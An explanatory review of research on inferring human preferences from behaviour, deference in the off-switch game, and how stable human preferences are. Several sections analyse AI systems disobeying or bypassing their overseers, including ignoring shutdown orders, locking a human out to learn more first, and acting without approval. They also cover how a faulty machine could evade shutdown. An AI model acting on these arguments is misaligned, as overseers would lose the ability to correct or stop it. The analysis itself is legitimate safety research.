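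They acknowledge that their framework still requires a choice between selves. Even when a model includes changing preferences, they write, someone has to decide which changes count as improvements. Their framework divides that decision into smaller ones, such as which baseline to use, how large the budget should be and when to ask whether Alice is satisfied. This makes a designer's assumptions easier to see and debate. They also propose stricter requirements for systems with more influence, which seems right, since a route planner has far less opportunity to change Alice than a companion she talks to every day.

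Nobody can observe the preferences and beliefs these limits refer to, so the system would have to infer them from what Alice says and does.

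## Can a system tell a person's mistakes from their values?

Every morning Alice tells her assistant that she wants to exercise, and every evening she watches television instead. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may prefer television and say she wants to exercise because it sounds better. Her assistant needs to know which is true, but it can't find out by watching her for longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this claim. They divide a person into a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her reasoning, habits and biases. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation:

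p(R) = π

An observer sees only the person's behaviour, π, and has to work out their reward function, R. Every possible reward function is consistent with π, because there is always a planner that turns it into exactly this behaviour. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π is enough to prove this.

What Alice says is also behaviour, so an explanation has to cover her mornings as well as her evenings. At least four do:

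| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, and loves television | Television 1, exercise 0; talking about exercise 1, keeping quiet 0 | Picks the highest score | Recommending another series |
| Perfectly irrational, and hates television | Television −1, exercise 0; talking about exercise −1, keeping quiet 0 | Picks the lowest score | Keeping her away from the television |
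| Indifferent | Everything 0 | Repeats her habits | Nothing makes a difference |
| Tempted | Exercise 1, television 0; being honest 1, keeping quiet 0 | Gives too much weight to whatever is close at hand | Making it easier to exercise |

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct the first three explanations for any behaviour, and call them degenerate. More data cannot rule them out, because the proof holds even when the observer knows what Alice would do in every situation. If a gym opened next door and she started going, the first explanation would give going there a score of 1.

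The ambiguity between mistakes and values is worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which an observer can reduce by watching a rational person in many different environments. If the assistant assumes nothing about how rational Alice is, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make the result at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

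### Why simplicity does not help

The idea that Alice is perfectly irrational sounds absurd, and scientists usually deal with absurd hypotheses by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether the simplest explanation would be the true one. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward function.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Alice's behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long. Any correct explanation, made up of a planner and a reward function, also becomes a program that reproduces her behaviour once it includes an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no correct explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits. A degenerate explanation adds a few lines to the program for her behaviour, such as "score 1 for whatever she does,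 then pick the highest score". If those lines also take 100 bits, this explanation is 1,000,100 bits long, at most 200 bits longer than the shortest correct one.

The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly temptation affects Alice, in which situations, and where her biases end and her preferences begin. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If each extra bit halves an explanation's starting probability, a true explanation that is 50 bits longer than a degenerate one starts out about a quadrillion times less likely. Evidence can't close this gap, because both explanations fit her behaviour perfectly.

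Favoring simple explanations also doesn't help distinguish the true planner and reward function from their negatives. Putting a minus sign in front of both adds almost nothing to the length of the program. The result describes someone who wants the opposite of what Alice wants and pursues it so badly that she behaves exactly like Alice.

Other measures of simplicity do not seem to solve the problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate explanations among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate explanations in the table, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect others to take their place.

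### What the proof leaves open

The first result, that any reward function can fit any behaviour, needs almost no assumptions. The results about simplicity depend on the programming language used to measure it, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is written as "0". That would be cheating, because the designer would already have to know the answer, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would rule it out.

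Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main evidence is that people's judgements of rationality vary so much. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which answers to a famous gambling puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the conjecture is false, the true explanation might be as simple as the degenerate ones, but its mirror image would then be just as simple.

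Alice may still have values that a system could learn, but the system would need a *normative assumption*, a premise about which behaviour is a mistake and which reflects a value, and it cannot get one from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They do not establish how much a system has to assume. Even a weak premise, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, would rule out the perfectly irrational Alice.

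The proof also covers only behaviour, and examining the person's brain might provide more information. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who decides to call. She may want to win the money, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that his cards are better. She calls in both cases, but her brain estimates the odds from the cards in the first and from his manner in the second. A researcher could tell the two apart, but only after working out which parts of her brain represent cards and which represent confidence.

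### Assuming particular biases

One way round the result is to tell the system in advance which mistakes people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. Its main bias is *hyperbolic discounting*, under which a reward that arrives after a delay d counts for only part of its value:

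discounted value = value / (1 + k × d)

Here k sets how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1, with delays in hours. Television is worth 4 to Alice immediately, while exercise is worth 10 but takes two hours to make her feel better. Ten hours beforehand, television counts for 4/11, or 0.36, and exercise for 10/13, or 0.77, so she plans to exercise. That evening, television counts for 4 and exercise for 10/3, or 3.3, so she turns on the television. One set of preferences explains both what she says and what she does, without treating either as noise.

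A naive person doesn't expect this reversal, while a sophisticated person expects it and takes steps to avoid it, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food.

Evans and colleagues tested the model on a simulated person walking through a small neighbourhood to find somewhere to eat. In three episodes, the walker ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, reaching the café by a long detour that avoided passing a donut shop. A model without time-inconsistency inferred that the walker preferred donuts. The new model assigned a 59% probability to a preference for the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed, a bare majority with a margin of error of seven points.

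Background information seems to have helped people more. In another experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and saw two earlier episodes that suggested the walker liked the café. They rated explanations based on temptation highest. Without this background, both the model and a separate group of people favoured other explanations, such as the walker not knowing that the noodle shop was closed.

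The model avoids the impossibility result because it includes only a few kinds of planner, none of them perfectly irrational. It also treats impatience as the bias and the undiscounted values as what the person really wants. Someone else could conclude from the same numbers that caring more about the present is one of Alice's values. Evans and colleagues judged the model by whether people agreed with it, and list finding a better standard as a priority.

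A system can also misread a person's values by accounting for the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A system that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

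Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more general starting point, resource rationality, which assumes that people choose about as well as their limited time and attention allow. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a related idea, that many biases were efficient in the environments where humans evolved. They think it would be extremely difficult to apply, and they object that it treats what evolution favored as if it were what people want.

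### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to have a neural network learn the planner from examples instead. They simulated twelve walkers in small mazes: an optimal one, five with different biases, and a noisier version of each. The methods had to infer which squares each walker wanted to reach or avoid. Shah and colleagues then calculated how much of the available reward a good planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals.

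| Method | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the walker is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the walker is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from 7,000 mazes with known goals, then infer the goals in 1,000 others | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and the goals together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn both together with no such starting point | 2.6% |

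Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only when the method had some information besides behaviour. The last row shows what happened without that information. For the optimal walker, the method with no starting point predicted 72% of moves correctly when the walls changed, compared with 64% for the method that started from a rational planner. Yet the goals the first method inferred were almost worthless. Success at predicting Alice's evenings is therefore poor evidence that a system has correctly inferred what she wants.

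Shah and colleagues were less impressed by learned biases than the table might suggest, because a neural network plans imprecisely. For the optimal walker, an exact planning calculation recovered 98% of the reward, while the learned versions recovered between 87% and 89%. The exact calculation assumed a rational walker, but it still recovered at least 87% for every biased walker that acted without noise. It recovered only 9% for two of the noisy walkers, so its advantage depends on the type of walker.

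Both successful methods also assume that a person has the same biases in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may use different shortcuts in different areas of life. For example, Alice may plan her work sensibly but plan her evenings badly.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to language models playing games. The models' stated preferences showed more concern for others and for the environment than their choices in the games suggested, which resembles the gap between Alice's mornings and evenings. Estimating preferences and imperfect decision-making together gave better results on most measures than assuming the models chose almost perfectly. These results don't show whether the method would work as well on people.

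### When the model of the human is slightly wrong

Every model of a person is somewhat inaccurate, so it matters how much a small error changes the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how differently they rank possible policies. Some errors do no harm by this measure, such as a wrong value for β, the parameter for how rational Alice is.

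An error in the discount rate is more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that in common models even a tiny error can produce a reward function at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one, which means the two are almost unrelated. Tiny errors about how the world responds to a person's actions can have the same effect.

Suppose, for example, that Alice values a point tomorrow at 0.90 of a point today, but her assistant assumes 0.91. The assistant could infer a reward function that includes a gain of 91,000 points for watching television and a loss of 100,000 points the next day. At the assumed rate these cancel out, since 0.91 × 100,000 is 91,000, so they don't change the behaviour the assistant predicts. At Alice's real rate the loss counts for only 90,000, so television appears to be worth 1,000 points more than it is. That error could easily outweigh her real preference for exercise.

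This is a worst case. A method that only considered modest rewards might never infer anything so strange, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results. The restricted set would still have to include the true reward function, which nobody knows. Skalse and Abate also leave open whether their result about discount rates extends to hyperbolic discounting, the form that Evans and colleagues used.

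Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more encouraging result. They also find that small, specially constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they identify conditions under which that error is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so improving the model would reliably help. Skalse and Abate reply that one of these conditions, that a single reward function fits the data best, fails in most real cases. A designer would have to show that the conditions hold for Alice before relying on this result.

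If a system models a person's biases accurately, those biases can help it infer what she values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone choosing whether to walk past a hole to reach a reward. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her choice reveals nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more.

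### Borrowing people's assumptions

People often judge which of each other's actions are mistakes. Most of Alice's friends would probably say that she wants to exercise and keeps failing to. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree on these judgements, and conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation.

Language models may let designers use these assumptions without writing them down. People constantly write about lapses, regrets and bad habits, so a model trained on their writing could learn to predict what they would say about Alice. The theorem still applies, because writing is also behaviour. A model can learn from text that most people would call her evenings a lapse, but a designer who treats their verdict as correct is making a normative assumption. That assumption is fairly modest and would be unreliable mainly where people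 disagree or share the same mistake.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found evidence that language models share a tendency to overestimate how rational people are. They asked five models to predict people's choices between gambles, using a dataset of almost 10,000 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave less rational answers that were closer to what people did.

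In a second task, the models ranked 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing it over two other sweets together is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is available. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's. People doing this task reason as if the chooser were almost perfectly rational, so the models seem to have learned a false assumption that people make about each other. Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The task also gave no background about the chooser, the kind of information that helped people recognise temptation in the café experiment.

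*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that language models copy human biases even when the text they learned from describes them as biases, so training on research papers about loss aversion could make a model more loss-averse. But a model could make a mistake itself and still recognise it in Alice, as people do.

Other recent tests measure whether models can infer goals at all. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports a benchmark for wearable assistants, which have to work out what the wearer wants from video, sound and other context. People chose the right goal from a list 93% of the time and the best model 84%. When models had to suggest a goal without a list, only 55% of their suggestions were relevant. Some failures come from missing input rather than from misunderstanding the person. In an example from *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*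 (2025), a man says he is looking for his keys, but the system misses the goal because the speech transcript is empty.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) comes closer to the problem of mistakes. A language model generates possible restaurant preferences for a person, then estimates how likely each step of their route would be under each possibility. The person may not know which restaurants are open, so the system has to separate what they want from what they believe. The system drew appropriate conclusions in the paper's first study. This kind of mistake is easier to detect because whether a restaurant is open is a matter of fact, while whether Alice's television habit is a mistake depends on what she values.

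*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) already uses a language model to decide how far to trust each human judgement. The model estimates how likely it is that bias affected each of a rater's comparisons, and training adjusts β for each one instead of using a single value. This improved reward learning even when the model detected bias imperfectly. The paper also warns of paternalism, because a language model is overruling explicit feedback. If Alice said she had enjoyed her evening in front of the television, such a system could attribute her answer to bias and give it less weight, and she might never find out.

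## Should a system defer to a person who makes mistakes?

If a system gives Alice's ratings less weight because it considers her biased, it may learn the wrong thing about her. If it discounts her order to stop for the same reason, she can no longer control it. But people do give bad orders, and a system that always obeys will carry them out. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced the question to a small mathematical model, and much of the later argument is about that model's assumptions.

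### The off-switch game

Suppose Alice's assistant has found a hotel for her holiday. Booking it is worth some amount, U, to Alice. She knows U, but the assistant doesn't, although its goal is to make her as well off as possible. It moves first and has three options:

- **Act**: book the hotel without asking. Disabling an off switch counts as acting, because it also removes her chance to object.
- **Switch off**: do nothing, which is worth 0.
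- **Wait**: propose the booking and let Alice decide. If she approves, the assistant books the hotel. If she refuses, she switches it off.

Their expected values are:

act = E[U]

switch off = 0

wait = E[π(U) × U]

Here π(U) is the probability that Alice approves a booking worth U to her. A rational Alice approves when U is positive and refuses when it is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U], the value of acting, or 0, the value of switching off. Waiting is therefore never worse than either. It is strictly better whenever the assistant assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, even if it assigns 99% to Alice liking the hotel.

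The advantage of waiting comes from the assistant's uncertainty. If it knew that U was 4, acting and waiting would both be worth 4, and any chance of a mistaken refusal would make waiting worse. For waiting to help, Alice's decision also has to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options.

Now suppose the booking is worth +4 with probability 0.75 and −4 with probability 0.25. Acting is worth 3 − 1 = 2. Waiting for a perfect judge is worth 3, because Alice prevents the loss. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the hotel is good or bad, the value becomes:

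wait = 0.75 × (1 − e) × 4 − 0.25 × e × 4 = 3 − 4e

Waiting therefore beats acting only if e is below 0.25.

| Alice's error rate | Act | Wait | Share of her refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 3.0 | 100% |
| 10% | 2 | 2.6 | 75% |
| 25% | 2 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 40% | 2 | 1.4 | 33% |

Acting and waiting have different results only when Alice refuses. When the possible gain and loss are equal, waiting is better as long as most of her refusals are right. This happens when she makes mistakes less often than the assistant would by following its own best guess. For example, an assistant that is 99% sure of its plan should wait only for someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time.

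Unequal stakes can change this greatly. If a bad hotel would leave Alice 100 worse off instead of 4, the same assistant should wait even if she is wrong up to 20% of the time. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example with the opposite effect. For the assistant in that example, a hotel's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so there is a 90% chance that Alice would like it. Booking has an expected value of 40, and waiting for her decision has an expected value of 40.5 if she is never wrong. If she is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. Her refusals add little value because a bad hotel would be only slightly bad.

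### Which mistakes matter

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine shouldn't defer to everyone. They say that if a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is a very poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

To study less extreme cases, they use a Boltzmann-rational human, who makes more mistakes when little is at stake. If the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is:

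advantage = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(the human overrules the machine's best guess)

π′(U) is the slope of π, or how quickly the chance of approval rises as the plan gets better. The first term is large when the machine is unsure and the human's decisions depend closely on U. The second is what the machine would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

In the simulations, a machine that was less sure than the evidence warranted was less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. This is a reason not to make every machine extremely unsure, even though the formula might imply doing so.

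Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any pattern of human error and any belief about U. Their version gives the human separate error rates for good and bad plans. If Alice refuses good hotels with probability v and approves bad ones with probability a, waiting in the worked example is worth:

wait = 3 − 3v − a

At equal error rates, wrong refusals lower the value of waiting three times as much as wrong approvals, because good hotels are three times as common. If Alice approves everything, v is 0 and a is 1, so waiting is worth 2, the same as acting. Wrong approvals alone therefore never make bypassing her better than waiting. An assistant that follows this calculation has a reason to avoid an overseer who refuses too often but not one who approves everything, even though approving everything gives Alice no protection.

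Asking also takes time. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) penalizes the machine for asking and the human for checking. If those penalties totaled 0.3 in the hotel example, waiting would be worthwhile only at error rates below 17.5%.

### Obedience and inference

In the off-switch game, the machine makes one proposal. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that receives a series of orders and can learn from them. At each step a human orders an action, and the machine either obeys or does what it estimates would serve her better. The paper calls the extra reward the machine earns compared with always obeying the *autonomy advantage*.

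If the machine's model of the human is correct, the best policy is to act on its average estimate of her preferences, given all her orders so far. Milli and colleagues prove that this policy never does worse on average than obedience, and that it is equivalent to obedience only when the human is perfectly rational. For example, a machine that has seen Alice order dinner a hundred times could detect when she presses the wrong button. The more mistakes she makes, the more the machine can eventually gain by correcting them, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

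The drawback is that the machine obeys less often as it learns, until it follows only orders that are already the best available.

Milli and colleagues then simulated what happens when the machine's model is wrong. Their simulated humans chose among ten actions, which differed in ten features that mattered to them. The results depended on the type of error:

| Error in the machine's model | Effect |
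|---|---|
| It includes features the human doesn't care about | More obedient than with the correct model, and still reaches the full advantage in time |
| It leaves out features she does care about | Less obedient than it should be, and can do worse than a machine that always obeys |
| It has the wrong value for how rational she is | No effect on a machine that picks the preferences under which her orders are most probable, but it can mislead the machine that would be best under a correct model |

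Missing features are dangerous because they make good orders look like mistakes. Suppose Alice often orders from a mediocre café because her sister runs it. An assistant that considers only price, taste and health might decide that she keeps choosing badly and start ordering elsewhere.

Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard. The machine obeyed its first ten orders and checked whether each one fit its model. If too many looked like mistakes, it treated its model as probably incomplete and obeyed from then on. This improved results when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now designers should err on the side of obedience. The experiments used only simulated humans, who made only random errors, so they don't show how large the advantage would be with someone like Alice.

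### When the machine is wrong about itself

These proofs require the machine's uncertainty to be accurate. Suppose that 75% of the hotels the assistant proposes are good, as before, but because of a wrong prior it assigns each one a 99% chance of being good. Alice is wrong 5% of the time. Waiting is really worth 2.8 and acting 2, but the assistant calculates 3.76 for waiting and 3.92 for acting. It therefore books without asking, which leaves Alice worse off by 0.8 on average than if it had waited.

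*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much damage a programming error can do. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for the assistance game.) In the paper's main example, a mistake reverses a sign in the machine's reward function in 10% of cases. Half the time, one action is worth −50 to the human, but the faulty machine scores it at +54 and takes it whatever she says. This happens in 5% of games and lowers her average result by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so no strategy gives her a positive result on average.

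Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it. If the designers instead hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the human can achieve an average of +0.9, but the losses return if the machine can find a route that avoids the button. Carey says a wrong prior belief would cause the same problems with only trivial changes to the example.

The trial period that Milli and colleagues propose would miss some of these faults. Carey imagines software that records a good action and a bad one under the same name. The machine would predict every order correctly during the trial, then perform the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the machine would ignore that order permanently.

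Carey concludes that a shutdown button should work even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. He proposes a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that overrides the machine when someone tells it to stop. The machine would also need some incentive to keep the module. He believes this is feasible within an assistance game but doesn't provide a design.

### When each side knows something

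Even with a correct model and a perfectly rational human, a machine can have a reason not to wait. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side private information. In one example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine knows whether the code for the job is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

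| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits for approval, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of +1. The average rises to +1.75 if the machine runs old code at once and waits only when the code is new. The human gives the same answers as before, but the pair also gets the +3 for running old code on version 1.0.

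Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the full number, the machine's best policy is to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she gets fewer chances to stop the machine.

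If the machine could tell the person everything it has observed, it could always wait without losing anything. Partial communication may not help. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the machine one more possible message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. They don't claim such games are common, and they leave out human error, repeated decisions and the burden of asking.

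In these games, bypassing the human gives her a higher score. She might still object, because a score may not include everything she cares about, such as having the final say over her own computer.

### Learning first and deferring later

A machine that waits for the human's decision commits itself to following it. Neth points out that a machine can have reason to learn her decision without having reason to make that commitment. Suppose Alice is wrong 30% of the time and refuses the hotel from the worked example. Her refusal lowers the chance that the hotel is good from 75% to about 56%, so an assistant that was free to choose would book it anyway.

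Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Besides acting, waiting or switching itself off, a machine that is unsure what people want can prevent them from shutting it down, study them until it has learned all it can, and then act on what it has learned. If Alice is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is worth 2.6. Discovering U for itself would be worth 3 to the assistant, minus whatever was lost in finding out. The assistant would gain by locking her out whenever that loss was below 0.4, even though her error rate is well under the limit of 25%.

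Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this as a limitation, because in their game the human's decision is the machine's only source of information. Repeated decisions give the machine another reason to stay on. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) consider a machine with 100 rounds to play. If Alice rejects its first proposal and tells it to shut down, it may do better by ignoring her and proposing something else in the next round. Giving her a third answer, "not this, but stay on", removes the conflict, because an order to shut down then means she expects nothing useful from the remaining rounds. They note that the machines in their examples tend to pause or ask again instead of carrying out the rejected plan, so a failure to obey need not be catastrophic.

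### Who judges the judge

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this behaviour is desirable or a flaw, citing Milli and colleagues as saying it is desirable and Carey as saying it is a flaw. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents Arbital's objection as part of a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed the assistance game.

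One side holds that deference should depend on how reliable the person is. A car that obeys a toddler is dangerous, and an assistant that carries out its user's mistaken instructions ignores what it has learned about them. On this view, if a machine has learned what its user wants better than the user can express it, the user's corrections can only make things worse.

The other side replies that a system allowed to judge its overseer unreliable has lost the property that made it safe. People most need an off switch when the machine is wrong about what they want, and such a machine will also be wrong about who is making the mistakes. Suppose Alice is right 95% of the time, but a fault has reversed the assistant's idea of what is good for her. The assistant would judge her wrong 95% of the time, so the rule "defer to reliable people" would lead it to ignore her. Nayebi's ranked values avoid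 this because they make the machine wait no matter how sure it is.

This reply is convincing about who should measure reliability, but it doesn't show that reliability is irrelevant. A car's designer can decide not to give toddlers an off switch, so the car never has to assess its passenger. But designers can't foresee every user and situation, so a general-purpose assistant would still have to make some of these judgements itself. Letting it judge whether to defer on ordinary orders, where a person can reverse the result, would be safer than letting it judge whether to obey an order to shut down.

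Researchers could narrow the disagreement by measuring how often people refuse good proposals and how often they approve bad ones, with independent judges deciding which proposals were good. They would need both rates, not just an overall figure, as well as the machine's own error rate on the same proposals. The most informative cases are those where the person refuses and the machine would have gone ahead. If such refusals usually prevent more harm than they cause, the machine should wait.

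Tests of machines that work properly could give the wrong answer about whether a system should defer. Suppose 99.9% of an assistant's plans are good, each good plan gains Alice 4 points, each bad one loses her 1,000, and she misjudges 2% of plans. Deferring to her is better than ignoring her, even though about 95% of her refusals would be mistakes. Her refusals would save about 0.98 points per decision on average and lose only 0.08. This result depends almost entirely on how she responds to the one plan in a thousand that is bad, and tests of properly working machines would leave that case out.

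Researchers could test this by giving some machines a faulty goal and seeing whether people stop them more often than sound machines without being told which are which. If people stopped both equally often, their shutdown orders would not indicate which machines were faulty, and the case for deferring to them would be weak. If they caught a substantial share of the faulty machines, even a high rate of needless shutdowns could be worth accepting. The test would have to include machines that hide their faults, since an overseer who can spot an obvious error may still approve a plan designed to look good.

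## How stable are people's preferences, and do AI systems change them?

Alice, Bob and the simulated humans in the obedience experiments have whatever preferences researchers give them. To find out how stable real preferences are, researchers can ask the same person the same question more than once, but a changed answer can reflect either random variation or a lasting change in preference. If Alice picks salad over fries on a random 80% of days, her choices on any two days will differ 32% of the time, however far apart the days are. If she instead always picks salad until she gives it up for good in June, her choices will differ only when one day is before the change and the other is after it. A model with a fixed reward function cannot represent that lasting change.

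### Repeated moral questions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each person took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and six of these pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 82 people for the larger of their two studies and analysed the 52 who answered at least half of the questions.

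People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three repeated pairs that had an obvious answer. On the three controversial pairs they did so 86% to 88% of the time, with a margin of error of about four points. Some people were perfectly consistent on these pairs, while others were no more consistent than chance. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, two of their answers to the same pair will differ about 24% of the time. The 19 people in the smaller study were more consistent, giving their usual answer 90% to 95% of the time on its three hardest pairs.

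Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the larger study, people could go back before confirming each choice, but they did so in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual ones. People were least consistent when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients almost equally. The Boltzmann model predicts this, since it treats choices between options of similar value as close to random. The study therefore gives the model some support, although the headline figures might seem to undermine it.

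Boerstler and colleagues also looked for signs that people changed how they decided. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. Because the method is imprecise, models of an imaginary participant who applied one fixed rule perfectly agreed on only 89%. The gap between 80% and 89% could come from people changing their rule between sessions, or equally from random choices, which the imaginary participant never made.

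### Raters who disagree with themselves

A similar test on ratings of AI replies found less consistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, Alice would be equally consistent if she chose salad on a random 80% of days. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. Slight preferences were less consistent than strong ones, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one reply much better.

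Existing datasets rarely repeat a question exactly, so *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores that each person gave on similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points in more than half of such pairs. In the PluriHarms dataset, they differed by that much in about a third. These figures probably overstate inconsistency, because two similar prompts can still deserve different scores.

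Some researchers treat annotators' agreement with themselves as a measure of effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes showing annotators some items twice and basing their contracts on how often their answers match, assuming that a committed annotator will usually give the same answer both times. Its analysis favours this over comparing their answers with experts' answers, especially when opinion is almost evenly split. The kidney study found that people were least consistent on such questions, so the scheme could penalise honest annotators for finding a question hard. Repeating only items with an obvious answer would be fairer, but would reveal less about how annotators handle difficult items.

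People may also fail to notice when their preference is recorded incorrectly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between AI replies and then explain their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the reply the participant had rejected and said they had chosen it. Participants failed to detect the swap in 91% of the 200 trials (95% interval 86% to 94%), and some praised details found only in the rejected reply. This suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is a weak check on whether the recorded labels are right. It doesn't show that participants would choose differently if asked again, since they were reading unfamiliar text and could no longer see the two replies side by side.

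Wu then trained reward models on data with 30% of the labels deliberately reversed. Reversing labels on the clearest comparisons left the learned signal largely intact, while reversing them on the closest ones nearly destroyed it. This is worrying because people are least consistent on close comparisons, although an inconsistent rater's answers go both ways and partly cancel out, whereas a reversed label is always wrong.

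### Passing moods and lasting values

Some changes in preference are systematic but temporary. *Constructive Alignment* reviews experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment described by its survival rate over the same treatment described by its death rate. Hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they judge risks, and scarcity makes people give more weight to urgent needs. The review gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

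These effects, like Alice's habit of ordering fries after a terrible day, don't average out with more data. But an assistant could detect the effect of hunger by comparing what Alice asks for before and after meals.

There is less evidence about time pressure. In the larger kidney study, people's answers were 93% consistent overall and 92% consistent when they took at least nine seconds, so extra time didn't make people noticeably more consistent. However, Boerstler and colleagues set no deadline, so nobody had to hurry.

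Broader values seem to last much longer. According to *Constructive Alignment*, people in different cultures organise their values around a few shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and abstract values persist over time across large groups. Surveys find that values differ between generations, though. One explanation is that early experiences shape people's values, so a society's values change as younger people replace older ones. This explanation implies that individuals largely keep the values they formed when young.

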